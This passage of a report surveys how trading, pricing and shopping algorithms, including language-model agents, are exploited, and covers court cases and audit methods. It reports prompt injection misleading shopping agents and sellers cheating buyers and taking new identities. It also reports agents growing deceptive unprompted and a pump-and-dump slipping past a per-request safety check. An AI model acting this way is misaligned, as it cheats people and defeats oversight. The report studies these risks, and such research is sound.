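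Pricing rules are probably easier targets than trading programs, because some are very simple. In 2011, two pricing programs on Amazon drove the price of a book about flies to $23,698,655.93, because one always charged 1.270589 times the other's price. An attacker could work out a rule like that from a few observations. Rocher and colleagues cite research suggesting that over a third of sellers on Amazon's marketplace use pricing algorithms, some of which update prices hundreds or thousands of times a day. At that speed, an attacker could try 1,753 prices within days.

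Markets with many sellers would be much harder to map. With 25 possible prices, five sellers can produce almost ten million combinations, and the attacker has to store and search every combination it can reach. Rocher and colleagues suggest that deep reinforcement learning could replace the map, but did not test this. They also assumed that demand depends only on prices and that every customer sees the same prices. If sellers charged different customers different prices, it would be harder for an attacker to observe its rival's rule and for an outside auditor to detect the attack.

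## Experiments with language-model agents in markets and negotiations

Large language models now trade, shop and bargain for people. According to Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, the brokerage Robinhood reported more than 150,000 accounts with AI trading agents by September 2026. Such agents learned most of their decision rules from general text before they entered any market. Unlike the two models in the ShapeLLM experiments, they usually don't retrain while they trade, so a manipulator faces a decision rule that stays nearly fixed.

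Thousands of users may also run the same model. A manipulator who finds one reaction that the model reliably produces can then exploit it against all of them at once. The manipulator can search for such a reaction in private by paying for access to the model, much as the attackers of KataGo practised on their own copy. *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a November 2026 survey, cites a simulated market in which language-model traders with similar prompts behaved alike.

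Finally, a false message can mislead an agent in the same way that decoy orders mislead traders in spoofing. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SoK* that software has long been able to make payments by itself, but now it also reads and acts on text from strangers. False messages cost almost nothing to send, while a spoofer risks a trade with every decoy order.

### One unsourced headline

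Wang and Saxena tested how predictably three models react to news. They wrote 108 market snapshots and gave each one to DeepSeek V4 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna three times, because a model's answers vary. Each snapshot described a share's recent prices and a holding of 300 shares, and the model had to buy, sell or hold. The snapshots combined nine recent price changes, three companies and two kinds of holding (just bought, or already down 3%). Half also contained an unsourced report that the company was under investigation for accounting irregularities.

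With the headline, Luna sold in 77% of cases, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in every case. They almost always sold the whole holding. Without the headline, Luna never sold. If the holding was already losing money, DeepSeek sold after large price falls (in 89% of cases after a 6% fall), while Gemini did so in at most a third of cases. The exact wording of the news mattered little. When the researchers replaced the investigation with a profit warning or the chief executive's resignation, DeepSeek still sold in at least 25 of 27 cases and Luna in at least 20.

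They also replayed four hoaxes that had moved real markets. The table shows how often each model sold.

| News item | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Fake press release about the company Emulex, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Tweet from the hacked Associated Press account, 2013 | almost never | 99% | 96% |
| Fake report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | almost never | 99% | 90% |
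| Fake tweet from the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Luna usually held its shares after the Associated Press and Pentagon items because, according to its replies, the news needed confirmation. Gemini sold in only 28% of cases when the Associated Press tweet named Barack Obama, as the original did, mostly because it recognised the hoax. When the researchers changed the name to "the President", it sold in 96%. A test that uses famous hoaxes can therefore make a model look more sceptical than it is, and a real attacker would write a new hoax.

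People believed the Emulex release too, and the company lost $2.2 billion in value in 16 minutes. The test has no human comparison group, so it doesn't show that the models are more gullible than human traders. But copies of one model are likely to make the same decision within minutes of each other, whereas human traders differ in what they believe and how fast they act.

To measure the effect on price, Wang and Saxena simulated a market with up to 800 agents that reacted as the models had. Each agent managed 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. With 100 DeepSeek agents, the invented headline made the price fall by at least 5% in 2% of runs. This rose to 92% of runs with 200 agents and to all runs with 300 or more. In one run with 400 agents, the price fell from $100 to about $91 and recovered within minutes.

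A short seller, who sells borrowed shares and buys them back later, could profit from this. Someone who sold 1,000 borrowed shares at $100, posted the headline and bought them back near $91 would make a little under $9,000, at the expense of the investors whose agents sold near the bottom. The simulation shows the price fall, but the short seller's profit is inferred from it. The simulated market was also about as thin as the market for a rarely traded share, and nearly every agent saw the headline, ran the same model and started with the same holding. The agents had no way to check the story, and being able to check it might have made a difference to Luna at least.

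*AI Agent Observability in Finance* cites Federal Reserve experiments in which language-model agents herded, or copied other traders, less than people did and relied mostly on their own information. These results don't conflict with the headline test, where the agents didn't need to copy anyone and sold together because they applied the same rule to the same news.

### Shopping agents and the text that sellers write

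A seller can also write text aimed at a customer's agent. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), from Microsoft, describes a simulated market in which customers' agents search for a restaurant or a building contractor, exchange messages with the businesses' agents, receive offers and pay. The researchers gave some businesses misleading descriptions of five kinds:

- invented awards and certificates
- invented reviews and customer numbers
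- warnings about food poisoning at competitors
- a *prompt injection*, which is text posing as an instruction to the model, here to always choose this business
- a stronger prompt injection, which announced an emergency and claimed that the competitors were closed or under investigation

These manipulations had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and little on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the stronger prompt injection affected Gemini somewhat. GPT-4o and two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much easier to mislead. Prompt injections often diverted all of their payments to the dishonest business, and fake awards and reviews also misled the two small models.

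Every model also tended to accept the first offer it received. Depending on the model and the market, the first offer won between 60% and 100% of the time, and the third almost never won. Sonnet 4.5, the hardest model to mislead, took the first offer every time in some conditions. A business could exploit this by replying quickly with a high price. This would be exploitation without manipulation, because it involves no false signal. A model trained to distrust false claims would therefore still be vulnerable to it.

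The study doesn't measure how much customers would lose this way. They would lose nothing by taking the first offer if the competing offers were equally good. But when their agents saw 100 search results instead of three, customers did 4% worse with GPT-4o and 65% worse with Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers suspect that poor early offers were part of the reason.

The contrast between GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 also suggests that any list of effective tactics will soon be out of date. The preference for options that appear early may last longer. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) again found it to be strong among AI shoppers a year later. The paper measures a seller's influence in money. If an agent is as likely to buy a product at $105 with a "bestseller" badge as at $100 without one, the badge is worth $5 (these figures are invented). The agents responded to some marketing cues and not to others,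 and this pattern was partly shared across models but differed from people's. The amounts are hard to compare between models, because almost any cue will seem valuable to an agent that pays little attention to price.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

When two agents bargain over a price, the weaker model tends to get a worse deal. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models buy and sell electronics, vehicles and property. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost and only the buyer knew its budget. To measure how much worse a weaker agent did, the researchers compared 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed, using deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1 as the baseline.

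| Weaker model | Extra paid when it buys from DeepSeek-R1 | Revenue lost when it sells to DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 2% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 2% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 1% | 7% |

The average price was over $1.4 million, so these percentages probably reflect the property deals far more than the electronics.

In some conversations, the seller exploited a predictable response from the buyer. The seller asked for the buyer's budget early on, and many buyers revealed it, despite instructions not to unless necessary. The seller then moved its offer towards that figure, sometimes above the retail price, and the buyer accepted. This happened mostly when the budget was generous, and the stronger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4.1, never paid more than the retail price. Weaker models also broke firmer rules; for example, Qwen2.5-7B exceeded its budget in about 12% of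 cases.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) repeated the comparison with people's own belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents bargained for them in four parallel markets. In two of these, a random draw decided whether each person got Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less; the median price was $12. One broken bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 with Opus and $38 with Haiku.

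The people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals as fair as the others rated theirs, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred their Haiku results. But goods changed hands only in one of the all-Opus markets, so nobody lost money because of Haiku. People might have examined a bad deal more closely if they had had to honour it.

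An agent may get a better deal by making fewer mistakes rather than by exploiting the other side. Several studies support this explanation. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) varied each side's bargaining power and found that the models mostly ignored it. Sellers in a weak position still opened with extremely high prices, and models often conceded more when they were in the stronger position. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) found that agents could usually work out what the other side wanted but didn't use this to plan their concessions. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply contracts, found that more capable models captured more of the available value and were better at avoiding contracts that would leave them worse off.

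Instructions to be ruthless made little difference either. In Project Deal, sellers whose owners had asked for hard bargaining got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices those owners had set. An agent with no plan can still be predictable, and a person or a trained attacker could learn to exploit its habits, but none of these bargaining studies tested this.

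### Sellers that cheat without an order to

In the Magentic test, the researchers wrote the dishonest text. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether sellers would cheat. Ten sellers and ten buyers, all running GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. A high-quality product cost $4 to make and sold for $8, and a low-quality one cost $2 and sold for $3. Buyers saw only the advertised quality and the seller's past ratings. A seller that passed off a low-quality product as high-quality made $6, compared with $4 from an honest high-quality sale, and the buyer lost $4.

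Ratings are supposed to discourage this, but they have known weaknesses. Lei and colleagues examined five. In every round, they asked each seller one multiple-choice question about each weakness, with an honest option and a dishonest one. They kept the questions out of the seller's memory so that they wouldn't affect its later behaviour.

| Weakness | How a seller can use it | Dishonest answers |
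|---|---|---|
| Reputation lag | cheat before the bad ratings become visible | 16.2% |
| Initial window | cheat at the start, when buyers know nothing about the seller | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance | build a good reputation on cheap sales, then cheat on expensive ones | 23.2% |
| Re-entry | abandon a bad record and start again under a new identity | 63.4% |
| Exit | cheat in the last round, when ratings no longer matter | 100% |

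The 43.4% for the initial window is the share of answers in which sellers chose to "exploit" the buyers' ignorance by selling low quality rather than make a good first impression. The researchers asked the question in all ten rounds, each time telling the seller to suppose that the market had just opened, so the figure doesn't measure how many sellers cheated in the first rounds.

The wording of the questions also casts doubt on the answers. The re-entry question told sellers that they had many bad reviews because of their own past fraud, whether or not this was true. The question on value imbalance asked whether they would cut their prices to gain a reputation, but they couldn't cut prices because the market set them. A question that offers a dishonest plan as one of two options may itself suggest that plan to the model.

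The sellers did cheat. In the runs with the questions, about 26% of the products they listed were low-quality goods advertised as high-quality, and they took a new identity about 11 times per run. In another set of results for the same kind of market, the cheating rate was about 13%. The true rate is uncertain because each set had only five runs and the results varied widely between runs.

The sellers' actions only partly matched their answers. They made about 48 low-quality products in the first round and 10 to 13 in each later round, which fits the initial-window answers, although these counts include products that sellers honestly labelled as low-quality. Their actions fit the exit answers much less well. Every seller said it would switch to low quality in a final round, and the prompt always showed how many rounds remained. If all ten had spent their whole budgets on low-quality products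 in round ten, they would have made 90, but they made no more than 13.

The sellers were far more honest than their instructions gave them reason to be. The buyers could afford everything on sale and bought it all, so sellers lost no money from bad ratings. A seller that cheated on every product could have made $54 a round, but the average seller made about $12.

The sellers were not instructed to cheat, but their prompt came close to suggesting it. It set profit as their only goal, allowed them to advertise any quality regardless of what they produced, and included a worked example of the profit from a false claim. The study therefore shows that GPT-4o will sometimes use a dishonest tactic that its instructions describe and permit. The simulated trader in *Learning Not to Spoof* provides stronger evidence because it had to construct its tactic from ordinary orders.

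Two other studies suggest that the behaviour is not specific to this prompt or to an old model. In *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents competed for contracts and revised their own strategies. They became more deceptive without any prompt that encouraged it, and produced justifications for the deception. Language models judged much of what counted as deceptive, so the results depend on their judgement. *Toolflation* (2026) tested newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, as sellers of software tools to other agents. The sellers started with the real vendors' descriptions and, without being asked to, rewrote them in ways that distorted the market. This is close to the Magentic test, except that the agents wrote the misleading text themselves.

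### Judging one request or the whole sequence

When an agent manipulates others through messages, its profitable order can look ordinary. Suppose one agent creates a digital token, keeps most of the supply, and privately asks a second agent to promote it. The second agent posts an enthusiastic message, other agents buy, and the first agent sells to them at the higher price. This is a pump-and-dump, but honest traders also create, praise, buy and sell tokens.

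In *Your Agent Says Yes*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) studied a safety check that judges such actions one at a time. Ten agents traded in a simulated exchange, and in some runs a second model inspected each financial request and could block it. The check stopped some of the suspicious sales, but it had no control over messages and no access to conversations between other agents, and blocking one request didn't end the scheme. In one case, it blocked a token's creator from selling four times, then let a later request through, and the creator held none of the token by the end of that round. The pattern became clear only when the researchers combined the messages, the orders and the changes in what each agent owned.

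This experiment does not show whether agents would invent such a scheme, because the prompts assigned the roles and described the plan. It also covers only eight runs with one model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Its finding about oversight depends less on who thought of the plan, since any check that sees one request at a time misses the rest of the sequence. Spoofing is hard to detect for a similar reason, because cancelling an order is normal and only its place in a sequence makes it suspect. Li and colleagues did not test a check that could see the whole sequence, so it is unclear how much more it would catch or how many honest traders it would stop.

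## Real cases: people and programs that exploited trading algorithms

Researchers write the rules that determine how traders react in simulated markets. In the real cases that reached the courts, people worked out how to profit from rules that firms had written for their own use and ran with their own money. Judges disagreed about when this is a crime.

### Timber Hill's repricing program

Timber Hill, a unit of the American broker Interactive Brokers, acted as a market maker in several thinly traded shares on the Oslo stock exchange. Its program usually kept both a buy order and a sell order in each share all day. When someone bought from it, the program withdrew the rest of its offer and placed new orders at higher prices. When someone sold to it, the program lowered both prices. It did this no matter how few shares had changed hands.

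The two men who exploited this were Svend Egil Larsen and Peder Veiby, according to Finextra's *Norwegian court acquits day traders in algo cracking case*. They didn't know each other. According to Norges Høyesterett, each noticed from watching orders and trades that the prices moved mechanically, and guessed that a computer was setting them. Since two strangers found the same weakness at around the same time, it can't have been very hard to find.

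They used the method from the market-maker example. They made a large purchase, then several small ones to raise the program's prices, then sold the shares back to the program. In practice, the program lowered its prices as they sold, so the last shares fetched less than the first. They had to finish the whole sequence within a few minutes, before another trader disturbed the price, and they sometimes lost money. They also ran the scheme in reverse, selling a large block, pushing the price down with small sales and buying the shares back.

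The charges covered 42 episodes for one trader, between November 2007 and March 2008, and 30 for the other. Before broker's fees, the first gained 243,000 kroner and the second 156,442, together about $75,000 at the time. Each made between 5,000 and 6,000 kroner per episode on average.

The exchange's surveillance system raised several automatic alarms, and on 14 March 2008 one of the shares became so volatile that the exchange halted trading in it. Prosecutors charged both men with market manipulation in June 2010. A trial court convicted them that October, gave them suspended sentences of 120 and 90 days, and confiscated 165,000 and 105,000 kroner. An appeal court acquitted them in 2011, and on 2 May 2012 the Supreme Court upheld the acquittal by three votes to two.

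### Why the Norwegian judges disagreed

All five Supreme Court judges agreed that the trades met the statute's definition of market manipulation. The small purchases looked like demand for the shares, but their purpose was to move the program's price. The resulting price was also artificial, even though it lasted only minutes. The court cited a European case in which a trader held a share at €73 for one second, long enough to buy 4,350 shares that were soon trading at €80.15.

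The expert witnesses argued that nobody was misled, because a trader who wanted the shares would have bought everything on offer at the lower price before paying more. They said an observer who saw the pattern repeat would realise that the buyer had some other aim. The court replied that only a trained observer would realise this, partly because other traders could not tell that one person was making all the purchases.

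The majority acquitted the traders because Norwegian criminal law lets a court make an exception when a statute's wording covers more than lawmakers meant to punish. It counted against them their clear intention to move the price and the lack of any respectable purpose. In their favour, it noted that the experts and many others in the market regarded the method as acceptable. The two men had traded openly and on a small scale, and had given no false information. They had also mostly bought less than the program was offering, which gave other traders little reason to think the shares were underpriced. Timber Hill had since stopped repricing in this way, so the market worked better.

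The majority also reasoned that a firm may sensibly choose a cheap trading program and accept that some counterparties will profit from its predictable behaviour, because a better program could cost more than the losses. The judges were reluctant to make it a crime for other investors to adapt to a programmed pattern. Even so, the leading opinion reached its conclusion "with doubt".

The two dissenting judges thought the program's rigidity made the conduct worse. A human trader who kept losing money this way would soon stop, whereas the program repeated its mistake until someone responsible for it noticed, and market prices were wrong for months. If the traders had wanted to expose a flaw, they could have reported it to the regulator. The dissenters also doubted that only Timber Hill was affected. The head of derivatives at DnB NOR Markets had contacted the exchange several times, and swings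 in one of the shares had affected the bank's products.

The trial court had similarly focused on the wider market. Slides published by the Norwegian financial supervisor, Finanstilsynet (2010), quote the court's point that the charge was for misleading the market, not Timber Hill. The slides add that it makes no difference whether a person or a machine starts the manipulation.

A month after the Supreme Court's judgment, the prosecutor in the case, Knudsen (2012), asked in his slides, *Robotsaken*, whether people were now free to manipulate a market when the other side was a robot. He advised caution because the majority had been in doubt and had decided on the particular facts, and because a new EU regulation was coming. He also raised the possibility that a regulator could take away the profits without a criminal conviction.

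Larsen, at least, carried on trading against algorithms. AmCham's *Norwegian day traders cleared of wrongdoing* quotes him telling the *Financial Times* that he bought shares cheaply because the bank UBS had forgotten to set a lower limit on one of its algorithms. The bank phoned to ask him to reverse the trade, and he refused.

### Coscia's decoy orders

Michael Coscia, an American futures trader, exploited a rule common to many trading programs rather than targeting a single program. The rule treats a large order on one side of the order book as a sign of where the price is heading. Coscia told investigators he had learned from watching his screen that more trading tended to occur when one side of the market was much larger than the other.

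In 2011 he commissioned two programs, Flash Trader and Quote Trader, to create such imbalances. They placed orders in the same sequence as the copper trades described earlier, using decoys worth up to $50 million. Once the small order was filled, they cancelled any remaining decoys.

Coscia made $1.4 million in about ten weeks. Other firms' losses were spread out and often small. According to the Seventh Circuit, a witness from the trading firm Citadel described losing $480 in 400 milliseconds, and one from Teza Technologies described losing $10,000 in an hour. A third firm, XTX Markets, said its losses were probably in the "low hundreds of thousands of dollars".

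A grand jury indicted Coscia in October 2014 for spoofing and commodities fraud. A jury convicted him on all counts the following year, and the judge sentenced him to three years in prison. The Seventh Circuit upheld the conviction and sentence in August 2017.

His defence was that the large orders were real. Anyone could have traded against them while they stood, and thousands of trades did take place. He also pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so cancelling did not set him apart. The court accepted that cancelling is normal. The crime was placing orders he had already decided to cancel, and the only real dispute on the spoofing charge was whether the evidence showed he had done this.

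Some of that evidence was statistical:

| Measure | Coscia's large orders | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Share filled, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 0.08% | 35.61% of his small orders |
| Share filled, Intercontinental Exchange | 0.5% | about 52% of his small orders |
| Share left open for more than a second | 0.57% | 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders |

Across all his trading, his average order was also about 16 times as large as his average trade. For other traders the ratio was between 0.9 and 2.6.

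The rest of the evidence concerned the design of the programs. The programmer testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy", and that he had designed the programs to keep the large orders from being filled. When investigators asked Coscia why only the large orders had this protection, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed." The jury had good reason to disbelieve him, since he had ordered the program himself. The owner of an agent that had learned to spoof could say something similar and be telling the truth. The agent's trading might produce the same statistics, but prosecutors would have no instructions to quote or programmer who could testify to writing the tactic.

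### How sandwich bots work

In the third case, the targets were themselves exploiting other traders. They traded on Ethereum, a public ledger that records cryptocurrency transactions in batches called blocks. A trade often waits in public view before it enters a block, and the sequence of transactions within the block can change what each trader pays.

A *sandwich bot* is a program that looks for a large pending purchase, buys just before it and sells just after it. Many Ethereum exchanges make this easy because they have no order book. Customers trade with a pool of two currencies, and a formula sets the price. In a common design, the number of dollars in the pool multiplied by the number of tokens must stay constant. Suppose a pool holds $100,000 and 1,000 tokens, and a customer is about to spend $10,000. Ignoring fees, a sandwich works like this:

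| Step | Dollars in pool | Tokens in pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| The bot spends $10,000 and gets 90.9 tokens | 110,000 | 909.1 |
| The customer spends $10,000 and gets 75.8 tokens | 120,000 | 833.3 |
| The bot sells its 90.9 tokens for $11,803 | 108,197 | 924.2 |

The bot makes $1,803. Without the bot, the customer would have received 90.9 tokens for the same money. The bot's purchase is a real trade, and the pool's formula responds to it correctly, so this is closer to front-running than to spoofing.

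The bot depends on the customer's purchase going through after its own. In a small pool, it can lose nearly everything if someone sells instead. Suppose a bot expects a huge purchase and spends $1 million on the pool above, which gives it 909 tokens. If someone else sells 1,000 tokens next, that seller takes out about $1,008,000, and the bot can then sell its own tokens for only about $42,000.

### Baiting the bots

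Bots protect themselves by keeping their trades secret until it is too late to change the order of transactions. Much of this protection came from MEV-Boost, open-source software that the company Flashbots introduced in 2022. A specialist called a builder arranges transactions into a block, and a relay passes the block to a validator, which adds it to the ledger. The relay first shows the validator only a header, or summary, and reveals the contents after the validator has signed the header, which commits it to the block.

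Two brothers, Anton and James Peraire-Bueno, ran a validator and found a flaw in this arrangement. The Jerusalem Post's *US judge acquits MIT-educated brothers in $25 million cryptocurrency heist case* reports the prosecution's claim that they planned the operation for months. The bots' past trades were on the public ledger, where anyone could study which orders attracted them. Chowdhary (2026), in *The 12-Second Relay Bug Behind the MIT MEV Acquittal*, describes what happened in April 2023:

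1. The brothers placed eight bait transactions that looked worth sandwiching.
2. Bots responded with their own trades, which went into a block together with the bait.
3. The brothers' validator signed the block's header with two important fields set to zero. The relay did not check these fields, so it revealed the contents.
4. The brothers swapped their own transactions into the block before it became final.

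The bots had bought tokens that they could no longer sell at a profit. In one example from the trial, a bot had paid $2.3 million for tokens worth $8.25. The brothers gained about $25 million in around 12 seconds.

A grand jury indicted the brothers in May 2024 for wire fraud and conspiracy. Federal prosecutors had never tried to use the fraud laws this way before. The trial ended in November 2025 with a deadlocked jury. On 16 November 2026, Judge Jessica Clarke acquitted both brothers on all charges, and there will be no retrial.

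Wire fraud requires a material misrepresentation, meaning a false statement that could influence the person or system receiving it. The zeros in the header were false, but the relay's software never checked them, so Clarke found that they "had no effect on the behavior of its recipient". If the relay had checked the fields and accepted the false values, the brothers' legal position might have been worse, even though the outcome for the bots would have been the same.

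The bait is harder to dismiss because it did influence the bots, and the brothers did not intend it to go through in the way the bots expected. This is manipulation by a misleading signal, in the sense used for learning agents. But Clarke found that the brothers' transactions contained no misrepresentations and, as The Jerusalem Post reports, "were not placed on a regulated market with rules prohibiting this conduct." She described Ethereum as "a trustless, highly adversarial environment with no terms of use". On this view, a bot on Ethereum is somewhat like a poker player, who has no right to assume that the other players' bets are honest.

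Clarke wrote that her ruling did not decide whether the conduct was right or moral, or whether it broke laws the brothers had not been charged under. Toon (2026) reports in *Code is Law* that cryptocurrency lawyers nevertheless welcomed the ruling for rejecting the prosecution's "honest validator" theory. Peter Van Valkenburgh, of the advocacy group Coin Center, had worried that this theory would let the government write its own code of conduct for validators.

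Clarke compared the case to the 2022 exploitation of Mango Markets, a cryptocurrency trading and lending platform. The platform let customers borrow against their holdings, valued at current market prices. Avraham Eisenberg drove up the price of the platform's own token, then borrowed about $110 million against his position, which had risen in value as a result. This resembles the simulated trader that moved a benchmark to profit from contracts tied to it, because the platform used the market price regardless of what had caused it. According to Toon, a 2025 ruling overturned the charges against Eisenberg on reasoning similar to Clarke's, and they remained overturned as of November 2026.

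### What separated the outcomes

The size of the gain did not determine the outcomes of these cases. The brothers took about 18 times as much as Coscia, who went to prison, and Coscia made about 19 times as much as the two Norwegians combined.

Coscia showed orders he never meant to trade, whereas Larsen and Veiby bought every share they appeared to want. Real trades limit a manipulator to showing only as much demand as they are willing to pay for, while Coscia could display 184 contracts for sale at little cost. But the Norwegian judges unanimously held that real trades can send misleading signals too, so the difference is one of degree. That difference also doesn't explain why the brothers went free, since their bait was more like Coscia's decoys than like a real purchase.

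For the brothers, the market's rules and the choice of charge mattered more. The American ban on spoofing covers trading on registered exchanges, and Coscia's commodities fraud charge did not require a false statement. Prosecutors had neither advantage on Ethereum. They had to treat the scheme as wire fraud, which required them to identify a lie, and the best candidate was two numbers that no program had read.

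Norway had a rule that covered the conduct, so the rules alone cannot explain the acquittal. Three judges relied on what people in the market thought acceptable and on how little harm they believed the trades had done. If one of them had voted the other way, the result would have been a conviction on the same facts. The judgment is therefore weak support for any general right to exploit a badly designed program, especially where other traders rely on the prices it sets.

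Proof of intent was decisive only in Coscia's case. The Norwegian traders clearly meant to move the price, but the statute in their case dealt mainly with effects, and the majority acquitted them. The brothers had planned for months, but this did not help the prosecution once the judge had found no misrepresentation. Clear intent is therefore not always enough to convict, and an agent may still be liable when its intent cannot be proved.

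### Would a learning agent have found these exploits?

People designed the exploit in all of these cases, and the programs involved carried out their plans. Larsen and Veiby worked out their exploit by watching the market, Coscia told a programmer what he wanted, and the brothers prepared a trap. None of the cases is evidence that a deployed agent has learned to exploit others unaided, as the spoofing agent did in simulation.

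These cases give some idea of which exploits a learning agent might find. Timber Hill's program offered good conditions for trial and error. It reacted the same way for over four months, a complete round took a few minutes, and a failed attempt with a small block of shares would have cost little. An agent that counted its profit only at the end of each round could plausibly have discovered the pattern. Coscia's method also gave quick results and allowed tens of thousands of repetitions, though an agent would have needed to learn when to cancel its decoy orders before they traded.

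The Ethereum exploit would have been much harder to learn by trial and error. A validator whose turn it was to add a block had to send an invalid signature at a particular moment, and only the full sequence would have made money. An agent would also have had little chance to practise, because a $25 million loss makes people look for the flaw. An agent that could read the relay's source code and reason about it, as people can, would not need to practise.

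### Why prosecuted cases are a biased sample

Court cases are a poor guide to how often, or how, people exploit trading programs, because a case begins only after somebody notices. Larsen and Veiby traded in shares so thinly traded that their activity set off alarms. The same sequence in a busy share might have attracted no attention, although it would also have worked less well. Coscia was even more conspicuous, accounting for 96% of all cancellations in Brent oil futures on the Intercontinental Exchange during the two months when he used his software. A manipulator who varied the size and timing of the decoy orders, or used them only occasionally, would be less likely to appear in a court record.

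Many targets also have little reason to involve the police. A firm that discovers a flaw in its program can fix it, and may prefer not to reveal that it was losing money. If Larsen's account is accurate, UBS tried a phone call instead. Other victims may never know they were exploited. The Citadel witness's $480 loss would be hard to distinguish from bad luck without the exchange's records of who had placed the orders.

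Prosecutors choose cases they think they can prove, which favours those with a clear plan and someone to testify about it. Both would often be missing when a learned agent exploits another program. The agent's owner might notice only that the strategy is profitable, and its victims might just see a run of bad trades. The absence of learned agents from these prosecutions is therefore very weak evidence that they don't exploit other programs in real markets.

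## Audits: how manipulation can be detected from behaviour

When there is no written plan or witness, a regulator or exchange has to look for manipulation in the agents' behaviour. What it can find depends on how much access it has.

### What an auditor has to work with

With the least access, an auditor has only a log of what an agent did and what it earned. Logs are fairly easy to obtain, because the owner doesn't have to reveal the program and financial firms are often legally required to keep records. But a log covers only the situations that arose, so the auditor has to estimate what would have happened in others.

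An auditor that can query the agent can run experiments by choosing the situations the agent faces. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, point out two problems with this. A pricing program may take in so much data about its market that tests can cover only a small part of the possible inputs. It may also behave well only under test conditions, as Volkswagen's cars did in emissions tests.

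An auditor with the code and training record can see what the agent's reward was, and so whether it had an incentive to manipulate others. But reading code takes expensive experts, may expose trade secrets, and reveals little about how a neural network will behave. The training record isn't enough to predict this either. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained the same small language model nine times to set prices against the same rival, changing only the random seed. The nine agents behaved much alike in training. But when each then played a copy of itself, seven pairs kept prices high and two cut them to cost or below.

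In a small enough pricing game, an auditor with full access to an agent's decision rule can compute the best response to it and compare what the two sides would earn. If the best-responding opponent would earn much more than the agent, the agent is exploitable. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (Luo, Schoepflin and Wang, 2026) applies this test to several kinds of pricing agent. Agents trained with one common method, which favours prices whose profit is still uncertain, kept prices high with their training partners, but a best-responding opponent could often exploit them. Some agents trained by Q-learning kept cooperating profitably even with their best-responding opponents.

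This calculation finds possible targets before anyone attacks them. In larger games, an auditor would have to train an attacker instead, and its winnings are only a lower bound on what a better attacker could win. Either method shows what an opponent could do to the agent, but not whether any real competitor is doing it.

### How the regret audit works

Hartline and colleagues designed an audit for collusion that needs only a seller's own logs. The audit is also relevant to exploitation because it measures how well a seller responds to its market. If the logs show that a seller could have earned noticeably more by replacing one of its prices with another, it was not competing properly. It may have been colluding, a manipulator may have been steering it, or its program may simply be bad.

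The audit measures *calibrated regret*, which is swap regret averaged over the rounds:

R = Σₚ max over q of (1/T) Σₜ πₜ(p) [(q − c)xₜ(q) − (p − c)xₜ(p)]

Here T is the number of rounds, c is the seller's cost per unit, and πₜ(p) is the probability that its program chose price p in round t. Demand at that price is xₜ(p), on a scale from 0 to 1. For each price p that the seller used, the formula finds the replacement q that would have raised its profit the most, and adds up these gains.

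The audit has four steps:

1. **Record.** In every round, the seller logs the price it posted, the demand at that price, and the probabilities from which its program drew the price.
2. **Estimate what other prices would have earned.** Each observed sale counts in inverse proportion to how likely the seller was to post that price. Suppose a seller posts 0.50 in 90% of rounds and 0.60 in the other 10%, chosen at random. Over 1,000 rounds it posts 0.60 about 100 times and makes, say, 40 sales at that price. Each of these sales counts ten times, so the estimate is that the seller would have made 400 sales by posting 0.60 throughout.
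3. **Bound the regret.** The auditor usually doesn't know the seller's cost, only a range for it. It calculates the regret for every cost in the range, keeps the lowest figure, and adds a margin for estimation error. The margin is large if the seller rarely tried some of its prices.
4. **Pass or fail.** The seller passes if the total is at most twice a target level r.

With enough data, a seller whose true regret is below r will very probably pass, and one whose regret is above 2r at every plausible cost will very probably fail. The auditor doesn't need the seller's code or its rivals' prices. A seller can pass whatever its competitors do by using a known learning rule that keeps calibrated regret low in any market.

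The 2024 version required the seller to give every possible price some chance of being posted in every round. A program that doesn't do this can meet the requirement by occasionally posting a random price. With ten possible prices and at least a 0.1% chance for each, it would post a random price in 1% of rounds. This costs the seller at most 1% of the highest price per round.

Some honest sellers would still object, for instance because they charge 2.99 and never 3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) therefore changes the second step. If a seller never posts some price, the audit uses the highest demand at that price that fits the data. Demand doesn't rise when the price goes up, so demand at 3.00 can be no higher than at 2.99. The seller could therefore have gained at most one cent per sale by charging 3.00, which hardly affects its score.

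Wider gaps matter more. If the seller in step 2 has a cost of 0.10 and never charges more than 0.60, the audit assumes that it would also sell in 40% of rounds at 0.70. Charging 0.70 would then raise its average profit in the rounds where it posts 0.60 from 0.20 to 0.24. A competitive seller that has never tested higher prices may therefore fail the audit. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit that reliably fails sellers with high regret can be more lenient on the same data.

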